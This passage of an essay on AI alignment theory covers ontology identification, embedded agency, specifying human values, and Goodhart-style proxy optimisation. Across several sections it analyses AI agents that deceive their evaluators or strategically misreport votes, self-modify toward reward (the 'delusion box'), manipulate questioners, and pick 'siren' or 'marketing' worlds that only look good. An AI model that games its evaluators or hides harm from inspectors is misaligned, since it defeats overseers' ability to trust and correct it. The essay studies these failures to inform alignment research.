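De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with finitely many states and the same sensors and actions, and it is too slow for large ones. Unlimited computation removes the speed problem and the risk that the search will return a mediocre translation, but it can't add information about which states the designer meant. The method deliberately ignores the names of the states and matches them by how they behave. If a diamond and a perfect fake give the same readings and respond identically to everything the agent can do, swapping them in the translation leaves the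 total unchanged. De Blanc's method is a candidate formula for carrying a utility function over to a new ontology, which Arbital's article claims nobody had, but it is far from one that could find carbon in quantum physics.

A more detailed ontology can also raise questions that the goal doesn't cover. Carbon-14 has six protons, like carbon-12, but two more neutrons. A designer who had never heard of neutrons wouldn't have said whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, though the answer hardly matters for diamonds. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once people know that minds depend on brain regions and particular abilities, they have to decide how much to value a creature that has only some of them. Someone handing over the human utility function would therefore have to include the answers to all such questions or a rule for answering them. If the function contained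 only the answers people give in today's terms, the AI would have to make up the rest.

### A machine inside its own world

AIXI's models of the world also leave out the machine that chooses its actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is outside his environment and interacts with it through inputs and outputs, as AIXI does. Emmy is part of her environment and is made of the same material as everything else in it. Any machine we actually built would be part of its environment, like Emmy.

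Giving Alexei a larger computer doesn't make it reason like Emmy. AIXI-tl is a finite version of AIXI that runs programs up to a fixed length, each for up to a fixed number of steps. If it runs a million programs for a million steps each, it needs about 10^12 steps to make a decision, so none of its programs runs long enough to simulate that decision step by step. Raising the limits doesn't help, because the agent's own computation grows with them.

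This makes it hard for AIXI to understand danger to itself. Suppose it has a robot arm and could drop an anvil on its own hardware. Some of its models stop producing observations at some point, which gives it a crude idea of an ending. But no model represents the hardware as what makes AIXI's choices, so AIXI can't work out from physics that crushing the hardware would end them. If a small knock once made the camera go dark, AIXI might predict darkness after the anvil too, and still plan what to do in the dark. It can't learn otherwise by dropping the anvil, because that would destroy it.

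Other parts of the world may also change the agent's program. Ring and Orseau studied this by storing the agent's code in the environment, which could read and rewrite it, while an infinitely fast machine outside the environment ran whatever code was there. Under some simplifying conditions, an agent with a delusion box then behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its code intact, because it can give itself the maximum reward for as long as it exists in its original form. An agent whose only goal is survival also stops exploring in some environments. If an action leads to the temporary deletion of its code, it may never try that action again, even after the action has become safe.

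An agent is much less likely to spoil its own goal on purpose. Hibbard shows that, under some common assumptions, an agent that can change its utility function will choose not to. The usual reasoning is that the agent judges the change by its present function, and a future version with a different goal would make less diamond. This doesn't protect against accidents, or against a present function that refers to the wrong thing. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) proposes agents that include themselves in their models, which should help them judge the value of extra computing resources and avoid being predicted by others. Hibbard finds it difficult to prove that an AI has ethical properties, so he suggests estimating and minimizing the probability of failure.

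Planning is also harder when the agent is part of the world it is reasoning about. If the agent is a deterministic program in a deterministic world, it will take exactly one action, and the designer has to define what "would" happen if it took another. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of itself. Suppose both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent treats the copy's move as fixed, defecting always looks better, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. But the two programs are identical and must make the same move, so they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each, and an agent that reasons this way gets 1. A diamond maximiser could make the same mistake when dealing with agents that can predict it, and more computing power wouldn't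 correct it.

Arbital's article sets all these difficulties aside by considering an "unreflective" diamond maximiser. In this scenario, the world contains exactly one hypercomputer, nothing can damage it, and there are no similar agents. Ontology identification is still a problem under these conditions, which is why the article treats it as the central difficulty.

### Proposed ways to point at diamond

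One of Arbital's suggestions is to have the agent describe the world in a language that the designer can read but that can still describe almost anything. A dynamic Bayesian network, the kind of model in Hibbard's example, is a simple candidate. It consists of variables and rules for how each depends on the others, so a program can trace what causes what. The hope is that the best model in a good enough language would already include diamond as a category. But the simplest network that fits the data might just simulate some other, unreadable program, which would leave the designer with the same problem as with AIXI.

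If the model is readable, the designer could describe diamond by its structure and have a program search the model for a match. The description might specify things made of six of one kind of part and six of another, each bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The program could search again whenever the model changed. This approach would work only if the designer could guess roughly how the agent would represent an atom.

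The designer could instead show the agent labelled photographs of diamonds and tell it to make more of whatever caused them. But a photograph has many causes, including the lamp, the camera and the person who chose the label, and a convincing piece of glass could have caused the same image. Commenters on *implications of automated ontology identification* disagreed about a related case, in which a program learns the right categories from a small set of answers to factual questions. If this requires an understanding of human values, the information about those values must come from somewhere. One reply was that it came from the assumption that there is a true boundary for the program to find, but that helps only if the program finds the boundary the designer had in mind.

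Arbital also describes a stranger problem with causes. An advanced AI may believe that distant superintelligences exist and could run many simulations of AIs with exactly its observations. It might then conclude that it is probably in one of these simulations, and that the superintelligences decide what causes its diamond photographs. It is sensible to have the AI ask its programmers when it is unsure, but it must first find them in its model. If it has defined them in terms of carbon atoms, a change in its model of physics can leave it unable to identify them too.

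A commenter on Arbital's article thought the diamond example made the problem look stranger than it is. The commenter argued that because the goal is so easy to state, people try to write it directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees is hopeless for real values. An AI that learned what a programmer is from its observations could use the same method to update the concept when its physics changed. This is a strong objection to AIXI-atomic as a picture of how an AI would fail, but a weaker answer to the diamond problem, because the designer still has to say which learned concept the agent should pursue and why it is the right one. The commenter also agreed that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

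### Simulating every design

One brute-force proposal gives the agent no utility function. The designer uses the hypercomputer to simulate the physical world, tries every possible program for an ordinary supercomputer, and builds the one that fills the simulated universe with the most diamond.

The first step is to find the right universe. Physicists write down the best laws they know, and the hypercomputer runs them from every plausible starting state. It discards any universe that conflicts with known facts about the Earth or precise readings from reliable sensors. It then inserts the supercomputer, with one possible setting of its memory, into each remaining universe, runs the simulation forward and measures the amount of diamond. It repeats this for every setting, averaging over many slightly altered universes so that the best setting can't depend on the exact position of some distant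 molecule.

This deals with several of the earlier obstacles. A program gains nothing by faking its observations, because the count covers the whole simulated universe. The simulation also includes the supercomputer as a physical object, so a program that drops an anvil on it scores poorly. If the physics were exactly right and the counting rule exact, the method would find the best available program without any theory of intelligence.

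Neither condition holds at present. Physicists have no single theory that combines quantum mechanics with general relativity. A program that could exploit an undiscovered law would score badly in the simulation, because its plans wouldn't work there. If the simulator doesn't represent individual atoms, it has to identify diamond by properties such as hardness, and the winning program would probably produce something else with those properties. The proposal therefore works best when the designer already has the correct ontology, which is also when it is least needed.

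The hypercomputer itself creates two further problems. If it is a physical object, a full simulation of the future has to include the hypercomputer running that simulation, which includes the hypercomputer again, and so on. The designer could seal the machine in a box and simulate only the world outside until the box opens, but no box is perfectly sealed. The simulated universes may also contain intelligent beings. If physicists inspect those universes to improve their theories, the inhabitants may be able to plant misleading evidence for them to find. The inhabitants have much less opportunity to do this if the machine reports only a diamond count for each program.

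### Preparing for a function that arrives later

In version C, the human utility function arrives only after the hypercomputer has gone. One answer is to search in advance for a program that would work with almost any utility function. The designer may keep one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, so there are 2^(8×10^12) possible files. The search treats each file as a program A that takes a utility function *u* as input, so that A(*u*) is an AI that is supposed to pursue *u*.

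The procedure also needs an ideal agent F(*u*), which runs on the hypercomputer and pursues *u* perfectly. For every A and every *u*, the designer asks F(*u*) whether A(*u*) is aligned with *u*. The designer then saves the A that F(*u*) approves for the largest share of utility functions and checks that this share is very close to 100%. After receiving the human utility function *m*, the designer runs A(*m*) on the ordinary computer.

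If this worked, it would be extremely valuable, because it would turn an unbounded solution into a program that someone could run. But it can't supply the unbounded solution. F has to pursue whatever function it receives, including the one for diamond, so anyone who could write F could already solve version A. F would also need a lot of information about the world in which A will run.

The agents must also vote honestly, but an agent that cares only about *u* has no reason to. Suppose there are 100 utility functions, including the human one, and two candidate programs. The obedient program pursues whatever function it receives. The other ignores its input and pursues a compromise between the 99 functions that aren't human. If the agents vote honestly, the obedient program wins with 100 votes. But if they know that the designer will insert the human function, 99 of them will expect more from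 the compromise. The compromise program then gets 99 votes and passes the check, and the machine ignores the human function when the designer inserts it.

The proposal therefore requires F not to vote strategically, so F cannot simply maximise *u*. It has to answer a question truthfully even when a lie would increase *u*. The designer also has to define "aligned" precisely enough for F to answer.

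Even honest votes may not be enough. If the test covers a million functions and the best program fails on one, its approval is 99.9999%, and the one failure could be the human function. The human function is also unlikely to resemble the others. If the designer generates test functions at random, most will look like noise and very few will involve anything like a person, so success on them is weak evidence about *m*.

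The designer could avoid strategic voting by having the hypercomputer, instead of voters, calculate how much utility *u* would assign to the result of running A(*u*). But the hypercomputer would then need a model of the world in which it can find whatever *u* refers to.

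## Could a designer write the human utility function down?

The most direct way to specify human values is to write the utility function out as a formula or a list of rules. A hypercomputer could evaluate any such function, however long, and find the action that scores highest. But every version people have proposed so far leaves out things its author took for granted, and a powerful search can find actions that score well only because of those omissions.

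### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), imagines the Outcome Pump, a device with a time machine inside. The user sets how likely each outcome is to make the machine reset time and try again. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails triggers one 1% of the time, a fair coin lands tails with odds of 99 to 1. The pump makes high-scoring outcomes happen, which is roughly what an exhaustive search does with a utility function. It has no mind, so it can't misunderstand its user or bear a grudge.

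The user in the story is in a wheelchair, and his mother is inside a burning building. The pump can't interpret English, but it has scanners, so he identifies her from a photograph and enters a function that rises with her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. The pump also has a regret button, and pressing it almost certainly triggers a reset, but a burning beam crushes him before he can reach it.

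Each new rule excludes one kind of disaster and leaves the others. The user wanted his mother to be alive, but also unhurt and not terrified. He would accept the family dog's death to save her, but might hesitate over a convicted murderer's, and has probably never considered whether her life is worth every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. A complete set of rules would amount to a table of his judgments about every possible course of events. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 essay that retells the story, compares this to writing a cake recipe for someone with no common sense. The recipe would have to forbid squid, gamma radiation and Toyotas.

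The pump is more dangerous the more strongly the function favours extreme outcomes. Suppose that, without the pump, firefighters had a 10% chance of rescuing the mother and an explosion had a one-in-a-million chance of throwing her clear. If the pump treats both outcomes as equally good, a rescue is still 100,000 times as likely as an explosion. If the pump is a million times as likely to keep the explosion, because she travels further, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue. A user who asked for only a modest distance might be fairly safe. The designer in version B has no such protection, because an exhaustive search picks the plan with the highest score, however unlikely it was to happen by itself.

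In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people citing the essay as a claim that a superintelligence couldn't understand human values. He says the essay is about how much information has to go into the AI's goals. An AI could perfectly predict the user's horror at the explosion and still cause the explosion if its utility function contained only distance.

### Simple principles and their refutations

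Some people hope to avoid the long list by finding one principle from which everything else follows. In *Fake Utility Functions*, also from 2007, Yudkowsky discusses the suggestion that a superintelligence should maximise complexity. Its defenders say that the AI would encourage mothers to love their children, because parent-child relationships are complex. But an AI searching for the greatest possible complexity would have no reason to stop at families. Yudkowsky also points out that someone who recommends complexity because it leads to parental love evidently values the love itself, and would not give it up if it turned out to be simple.

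In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) put established moral theories through a similar test. They imagine an unstoppable genie that enforces whatever theory it receives, literally and throughout the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, the genie might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating its best moment forever. If told to minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If told to satisfy people's desires, it could rewire their brains so that they want only to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm admit they can't show that every moral theory would fail, and they name more than a dozen they did not examine.

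Forum users turned this kind of criticism into a contest in 2011. In *The Friendly AI Game*, players proposed utility functions and others explained how each would go wrong if a superhuman AI pursued it. The idea for the game came from a proposal for an AI whose utility function depends only on one small geographical area. Such an AI would probably convert the rest of the universe into a factory for improving that area.

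Another player suggested an AI whose only desire is to answer yes-or-no questions correctly. One objection, which still applies in the thought experiment, was that the AI could alter people so that they ask easy questions as fast as possible. Another objection in the same reply was that the AI would turn the surrounding universe into computing hardware. That one doesn't apply, because the AI in the thought experiment already has all the computation it could use.

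A more careful proposal had the AI submit every plan to a simulated copy of its designer and carry out only the plans the copy approved. A critic replied that the AI could make ten thousand small changes that were each harmless but added up to a catastrophe. The AI would have to summarise its plans so that a human could follow them. To do that well, it would need to know which details mattered morally, and an AI that knew this would hardly need supervision.

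Most proposals in the game were only a sentence or two long, so their failure is weak evidence that a specification experts had worked on for years would also fail. The player who started the thread warned that even a proposal nobody could refute would not be proven friendly. The game shows that finding a flaw is much easier than writing a function without one, and a hypercomputer would search for flaws far more thoroughly than the players did.

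### Defining a value by example

A designer who can't define happiness could try to teach the machine to recognise it from examples. In 2001 Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then using what they learn as the basic emotional values of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that the AI might cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not mistake tiny pictures for real ones.

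In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky answers with a counting argument. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept such as "smile" divides the images into those that count and those that don't, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each yes-or-no label on a new image rules out half of the remaining concepts. After a million labels, 2^(2^65,536 − 1,000,000) concepts still fit the data, and narrowing them to one would require labeling every possible image.

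Solomonoff induction would favour the simplest remaining concept, and one that includes the microscopic faces may well be simpler than one that excludes them. A machine that chose that concept would not be wrong about the images, because the people who labelled them had never seen a microscopic face and so never had to decide whether it counted.

Some of these decisions are moral. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, a brain-damaged American woman whose life support was the subject of a long legal dispute. A machine trained on labelled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would have no evidence about whether turning off her life support was murder, because no ancient Greek was ever on life support.

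The counting argument also applies to human learners, yet children learn what a smile is from relatively few examples. They can do this because they generalise in much the same way as the people who teach them. So the argument doesn't rule out that a machine that generalises similarly would learn the intended concept. But even if a machine understood smiles perfectly, making people smile would be a bad goal, since a superintelligence could achieve it by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles.

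### Are human values long, unknown or fragile?

Arguments against direct specification often treat three claims as one: that the shortest description of human values is long, that nobody knows it, and that leaving out one part would ruin the result. None of these implies the others. For example, a forgotten password is short but unknown, and a photograph takes millions of bits to store, but one wrong pixel does not ruin it.

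The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs it. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky says that the Kolmogorov complexity of a person's judgments is finite but not small. His main reason, given in *Fake Utility Functions*, is that evolution left people with many separate desires. For example, a mother's love for her daughter doesn't depend on any more basic value, and a child's love for a parent is a different desire.

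The human genome limits how long the innate part of the description can be. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four possibilities, so it holds about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. People's innate values have to come from that information together with the cells and surroundings that turn DNA into a person. Much of the genome has nothing to do with values, so the innate part could be far shorter.

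This limit counts against the idea that human values are endlessly complicated, but it doesn't make them simple. As text, 750 megabytes would fill about a thousand long novels, which is far longer than any moral principle. The limit also leaves out everything people learn to value from their families and cultures. And the genome is more like a recipe for building someone who has values than a list of them, so a designer with the full sequence would still need a way to work out the values from it.

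Rich and varied human lives are weaker evidence for complex values than they may seem. Wei Dai's 2010 forum post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* distinguishes complex values from complex outcomes. The rule for winning at chess fits in a sentence, but players trying to win produce intricate games. Similarly, a few simple desires could produce complicated societies when billions of people pursue them in a complicated world. Conversely, a utility function with a thousand terms may have a monotonous best outcome if one term is much easier to increase than the rest. The case for complex values therefore has to rest on the desires themselves, as Yudkowsky's does. Someone who thinks those desires all derive from a few basic ones can still dispute it.

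Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, and a hypercomputer could run a program however slow it was. The shortest description of human values might be a program that simulates the physical universe, finds the Earth and reads the values from people's brains. Such a program could be much shorter than a list of everything people care about. But the designer would have to know how to write the part that reads the values.

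Unlimited computation does little to reduce this ignorance. A halting oracle could find the shortest program for any finite table of utilities, but the designer would first have to supply the table. Introspection may not help much either. Muehlhauser and Helm describe a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which men looked at photographs of two women and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected, then asked him to explain his choice. Very few noticed the swap, and those who missed it readily gave reasons for preferring the woman they had rejected. One man said "I like her smile", although the woman he had chosen had a solemn face.

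People whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected can invent reasons in a similar way. When researchers showed one patient the word "walk" so that only his right hemisphere processed it, he got up and left. Asked why, he used his left hemisphere to answer that he wanted a drink from the fridge.

Muehlhauser and Helm also cite experiments in which the smell of fresh bread, a faint bad odour or a feeling of cleanliness affected people's moral judgments. These experiments deserve less weight, because psychologists have often failed to reproduce small effects of this kind. The other results are good reason to distrust people's explanations of their choices. They are weaker evidence that people don't know what matters most to them, since a man who can't explain why he prefers one face to another may still be right that he loves his children. Nor are they evidence about how long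 a description of human values would be, because people could be just as wrong about a simple set of values.

The remaining claim is that human values are fragile, meaning that an AI could get nearly all of them right and still produce a terrible future. One example in Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* is a superintelligence that wants everything for us that we want for ourselves, except control over our own lives. Muehlhauser later described an AI whose utility function omits only novelty, so it fills the solar system with tiny minds that replay the single best experience until the Sun explodes.

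These examples show that some omissions would be disastrous, but probably not all. If the designer forgot that people like ice cream but remembered to let them run their own lives, people could make ice cream themselves. Theorems about optimising a proxy show more exactly when an omission matters.

Direct specification is therefore hard mainly because nobody knows what to put in the description, and a mistake in the wrong place could be fatal. Length is a smaller obstacle. If the shortest description took a million bits, it would be about as long as a novella, and people often write works of that length.

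### How much would people and machines have to communicate?

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives a mathematical argument that encoding "all human values" is intractable. In the model, *N* agents, some human and some AI, consider *M* objectives. For each objective, the world is in one of *D* possible states, and a function gives every state a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different private information and may assign the states different probabilities. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε. The model allows a small chance that they fail to reach this agreement.

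Nayebi proves that in the worst case the agents must exchange at least some constant multiple of

*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

bits. Ten times as many objectives therefore require ten times as many bits, and ten times as many agents require a hundred times as many. Unlimited computing power doesn't reduce the cost, because the formula counts the information the agents must exchange and ignores the time they spend thinking.

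The proof makes these assumptions:

- The number of states is finite.
- The agents are perfectly rational and update their probabilities by Bayes' rule.
- Each agent knows which states the others could tell apart, though not what they have actually seen.
- Messages arrive intact and nobody lies.
- The objectives and starting beliefs are the hardest ones for the agents, so other cases may cost much less.

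Apart from the last, these conditions mostly favor agreement. Nayebi argues that limited reasoning, noise or dishonesty would only make agreement harder. He also proves that agents with unlimited computation can always reach agreement, using a number of messages that grows linearly with *D* and polynomially with *M* and *N*. For agents with limited computation, his method's running time can grow exponentially with *D*. In one of his examples, two agents with a single objective and very loose standards of agreement would need more basic operations than there are atoms in the universe.

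The general formula is less of a problem for the designer in version B. With 1,000 objectives, 10 agents and an ε of about 0.001, it gives a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, times the unknown constant. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if the number of objectives grows with the number of states. Just 100 yes-or-no facts about the world allow about 10^30 states, far too many for each to have its own objective. But the thought experiment assumes one utility function and only two agents, the designer and the AI, so *M* = 1, *N* = 2 and the formula gives about 40 bits.

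Nayebi also has a stronger result, in which the required communication grows in proportion to *D* as well, even with unlimited computation. This could be a serious obstacle for a project with several aims. But the proof assumes at least two objectives, so it doesn't cover the single function in version B. It also applies only to methods in which each bit of a message changes the relative likelihood of different states by a limited factor, and in which the agents first work out a shared set of starting probabilities in a particular way. Finally, it requires the agents' initial knowledge to have a special structure.

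The model is also limited because all its agents use the same scoring function for each objective. They disagree about the expected score because they disagree about which state the world is in. Disagreements about values enter the model only if the states include facts about what people want. The theorems therefore measure how much agents must communicate to agree on expected scores once someone has defined the scoring functions.

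The results apply more directly to real projects, which have to satisfy many people with many aims. Nayebi recommends finding a small set of values that people can agree on and checking most carefully where mistakes would be dangerous. An earlier version of the work (Nayebi, 2025) also suggests ways to avoid very large sets of tasks or make coordination more efficient.

### Hibbard's case for learning instead of writing

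In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Muehlhauser and Hibbard agreed that any summary of human values a person could write would be inaccurate. Hibbard thought machines should therefore learn the values statistically. He compared the problem to language. Linguists had spent generations writing down grammatical rules, but programs based on those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned from large amounts of real language did better. People who know each other well learn each other's values, so Hibbard expected a much more intelligent machine to be able to do the same. He added that human values are part of the world, so AIXI's model of the world would include them.

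Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that became MIRI, accepted that a superintelligence could learn human values, if asking it to do so made sense at all, but objected that this ability wouldn't give it the goal of satisfying them. The designer would still have to write "learn human values and maximise their satisfaction" as a utility function. That means deciding whether infants or uploaded minds count as human, and whether "values" means the signals in the brain's reward system or what people would want after reflection. He thought people were too confused about these questions to give a program the answers. Having human values somewhere in AIXI's model doesn't help either, because of the problem of ontology identification.

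Hibbard replied that the function might not need to be perfect. He argued that every reasonable person rates human extinction as maximally bad, so a broad range of imperfect ways of turning people's values into a utility function would steer an AI away from it. Muehlhauser objected that many people think some fates are worse than death, and that some philosophers believe painless extinction would be better than continued suffering. Hibbard then changed "maximally" to "nearly maximally" and withdrew the word "broad".

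Hibbard seems right that avoiding human extinction is an easier target than creating a good future. But Muehlhauser pointed out that an AI that avoided extinction could still keep people in zoos or lobotomise them. Hibbard was more worried about an AI that learned its owners' values accurately and used them to dominate everyone else. The thought experiment removes that danger by assuming a single human utility function.

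The comparison with language is a strong argument against writing human values down by hand, but a weaker argument that a machine could learn them the same way. A program that learns language can predict the next word in a text and check its prediction against the word that follows. Records of human behaviour provide no such check for values, because they show what people did, and people often do things they don't value.

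## What happens if the function is almost right?

A designer who can't write the human utility function exactly may still write a close approximation, called a proxy, which only partly agrees with it. A weak machine with a good proxy may do little harm, because it will mostly find ordinary plans, on which the two functions agree. An unlimited machine compares every possible plan and carries out the one with the highest score, so it has a good chance of choosing a plan that the proxy rates far too highly.

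### One missing term

Suppose people value three things, *a*, *b* and *c*, and have 3 units of some resource to divide among them. The true utility function is

U = ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 3

Because of the logarithms (ln), each extra unit of a thing adds less utility than the one before, and having none of any one thing is infinitely bad. The best division is one unit each, which gives a utility of 0. The designer forgets *c*, so the proxy is ln *a* + ln *b*, and the machine raises it by moving resources from *c* to *a* and *b*.

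| *c* | *a* and *b*, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.39 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.495 | 0.80 | −3.80 |
| 0.000001 | almost 1.5 | 0.81 | −13.00 |

Reducing *c* from 2 to 1 raises both functions, so a designer who tested the proxy only in this range would think it worked. Reducing *c* further to 0.9 barely lowers true utility. But between the last two rows, the proxy rises by less than 0.01 while true utility falls by more than 9. The proxy cannot exceed about 0.811, and an unlimited search will reduce *c* almost to zero to get as close to that limit as possible.

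Other mistakes do much less harm. If the designer includes *c* but gives it half its proper weight, the machine chooses 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6, and true utility is only −0.15.

If the proxy's value for every plan is within ε of the true value, the plan with the highest proxy score is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the proxy can overrate the chosen plan by at most ε and underrate the best plan by at most ε. The difficulty is that this bound must hold even for plans nobody has thought of. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a forum post, considers a weaker guarantee, in which researchers have limited the probability that two value functions differ by more than a set tolerance across a sample of possible worlds. If the functions differ badly in one world out of a billion, random selection would almost never pick that world, but an exhaustive search will pick it if it has the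 highest score.

### When an omission leads to disaster

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when leaving something out of a utility function is certain to end badly. In their model, people want more of each of several attributes of the world, but the attributes compete for limited resources. Each attribute has a minimum value. A robot gradually changes the world to increase a proxy utility function that depends on only some of the attributes.

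If the robot's changes eventually settle down, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the resources to raise something in the proxy. This need not be terrible, since the floor might be harmless. The main theorem therefore looks at the set of states

{*s* : C(*s*) ≤ 0 and U(*s*) ≥ *u*}

where C(*s*) ≤ 0 means that there are enough resources for state *s*, U is true utility, and *u* is any level of utility. Suppose this set is compact for every *u*, which roughly means that a change in any direction, if it goes far enough, becomes either impossible or worse than *u*. Then for every incomplete proxy and every *u*, however low, the robot eventually pushes true utility down to *u* or below, provided an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If the set isn't compact for some *u*, some incomplete proxy can escape this result.

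Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention. The system starts with high diversity and well-being. Whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy, true utility eventually falls below its starting level.

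The theorem depends heavily on compactness and on the low floor. Compactness usually comes from diminishing returns. Under some technical conditions, it holds if the value people get from an attribute, relative to the resources it uses, shrinks towards zero as they get more of it. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example without diminishing returns, in which the resource limit is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. A unit of *y* uses the same resources as a unit of *x* but adds twice as much true utility, so putting everything into *y* is best according to both functions, and leaving *x* out of the proxy does no harm.

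The floor limits the damage. The logarithm example fits the theorem if we take ln *a*, ln *b* and ln *c* as the attributes, since these can fall without limit. If a law of nature kept *c* from dropping below 0.5, true utility would never fall below −0.25.

Neth objects that the theorem only describes what would happen if the floors were low, and that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. The second objection matters for the thought experiment because, as de Blanc showed, an agent like AIXI may be unable to compare policies at all if its utility function is unbounded. The designer therefore has good reason to want a bounded function, which the theorem doesn't cover.

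Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, needs neither compactness nor unbounded utility. It assumes that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that every possible world with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's world. Since optimising the proxy drives all omitted attributes to their floors, the resulting world must be worse than today's. The condition requires only a ranking of worlds, so it can hold whether or not utility has a lower limit.

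Actual Balance also helps explain why leaving freedom out of the function would be much worse than leaving out ice cream. A world with as little freedom as possible would very plausibly be worse than ours no matter what else it contained.

These results cover where optimisation ends up but not how quickly it gets there. Neth regards this as a limitation, since a real organisation may benefit from a proxy for years before the proxy does any harm. It matters less here because a hypercomputer can go straight to the plan that scores best on the proxy.

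### How large the errors can get

A function can also be wrong in ways other than leaving out an attribute. Another approach is to treat each plan's proxy score as its true value plus an error, then examine the plans that score highest. This is a precise version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it.

The answer depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose true values and errors are independent and follow the same normal distribution, with an average of 0. A plan that scores 10 then has an average true value of 5, and a plan that scores 100 has an average true value of 50. Searching harder continues to help, although true value rises on average by only half as much as the score.

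Now suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has a heavy tail, meaning that it produces huge values far more often. A plan that scores 10 now has an average true value of about 0.2, and one that scores 100 has an average of about 0.02. Almost all of the highest-scoring plans are ordinary plans with enormous errors.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves similar results for a method developers use to train language models, which penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which de Blanc also used to compare models of the world. If the errors have a heavy tail, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no gain in true utility, despite the penalty. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this lack of improvement. If the errors have a light tail and are independent of true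 value, the best policy under the penalty can reach any level of true utility.

The outcome can be even worse if the errors aren't independent of true value. In an example adapted from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), true values average 1, and plans with low true values tend to have larger errors. Plans with an error of 20 have an average true value of 0.1, so the search selects for bad plans. A light tail doesn't necessarily help, and in this family of examples it makes true value fall faster. This dependence seems likely in practice, because a plan that deceives its evaluators probably has both a large error and a low true value.

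*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes weak Goodhart, where further optimisation becomes useless, from strong Goodhart, where it becomes harmful. It argues for a principled limit on how far anyone should optimise a general-purpose AI, and counts limited data as a source of error in the objective. Ordinary examples, like the labelled images of smiles, reveal little about the strangest plans, where the largest errors are likely to be.

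### Worlds that only look good

Stuart Armstrong's siren worlds show what such a plan might look like. In his thought experiment, a malevolent superintelligence can only design future worlds and show them to us, but any world we approve becomes real. The AI would design a siren world, which we would find irresistible on inspection but which would contain terrible suffering where we would never look. It might even let us make discoveries there that seemed to deepen our understanding of our own values. The AI could hide the suffering because a whole universe is far too complicated for people to inspect fully.

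The argument works without the malevolent AI. A siren world is one of the possible worlds, so a search through all of them will find it even if nobody designed it. Siren worlds may be rare compared with good worlds that also pass inspection, since hiding suffering takes resources. But Armstrong thinks the top of the ranking will mostly contain "marketing worlds", which do whatever best impresses the inspector. A population of puppets can spend every moment appearing happy to a hypothetical observer, while truly happy people would spend their time on other things.

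One reader objected that the things people value depend on one another. An engineer who asks for a fast, efficient car and forgets to mention aerodynamics won't get a car shaped like a brick, because that would be slow. The reader argued that a world that is free, educated and fair will likewise probably be good in most of the ways we forgot to list. Armstrong replied that the search would replace real liberty with the appearance of liberty whenever that improved the score, and that nobody knows how to define liberty in code.

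Both are partly right. An omission does little harm if the missing thing helps produce the things in the function, as good aerodynamics helps produce speed, but it is dangerous if the missing thing competes with them for resources, as *c* does in the logarithm example. The reader's argument is weaker against an unlimited search, because if there is a higher-scoring way to produce the listed things without the unlisted ones, the search will find it.

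Alex Turner makes a related argument about any AI that searches for plans that some evaluator will rate highly. In his example, a mother wants her son to work hard and behave well. She could make him care about those things, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. At first both versions of the boy study. As he gets cleverer, the boy who cares about evaluations notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates any plan that involves being near the teacher. Eventually he finds that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make her give a score of 10 million, when a good day at school gets 8 or 9. The boy who cares about working hard and behaving well has no reason to look for such a pattern.

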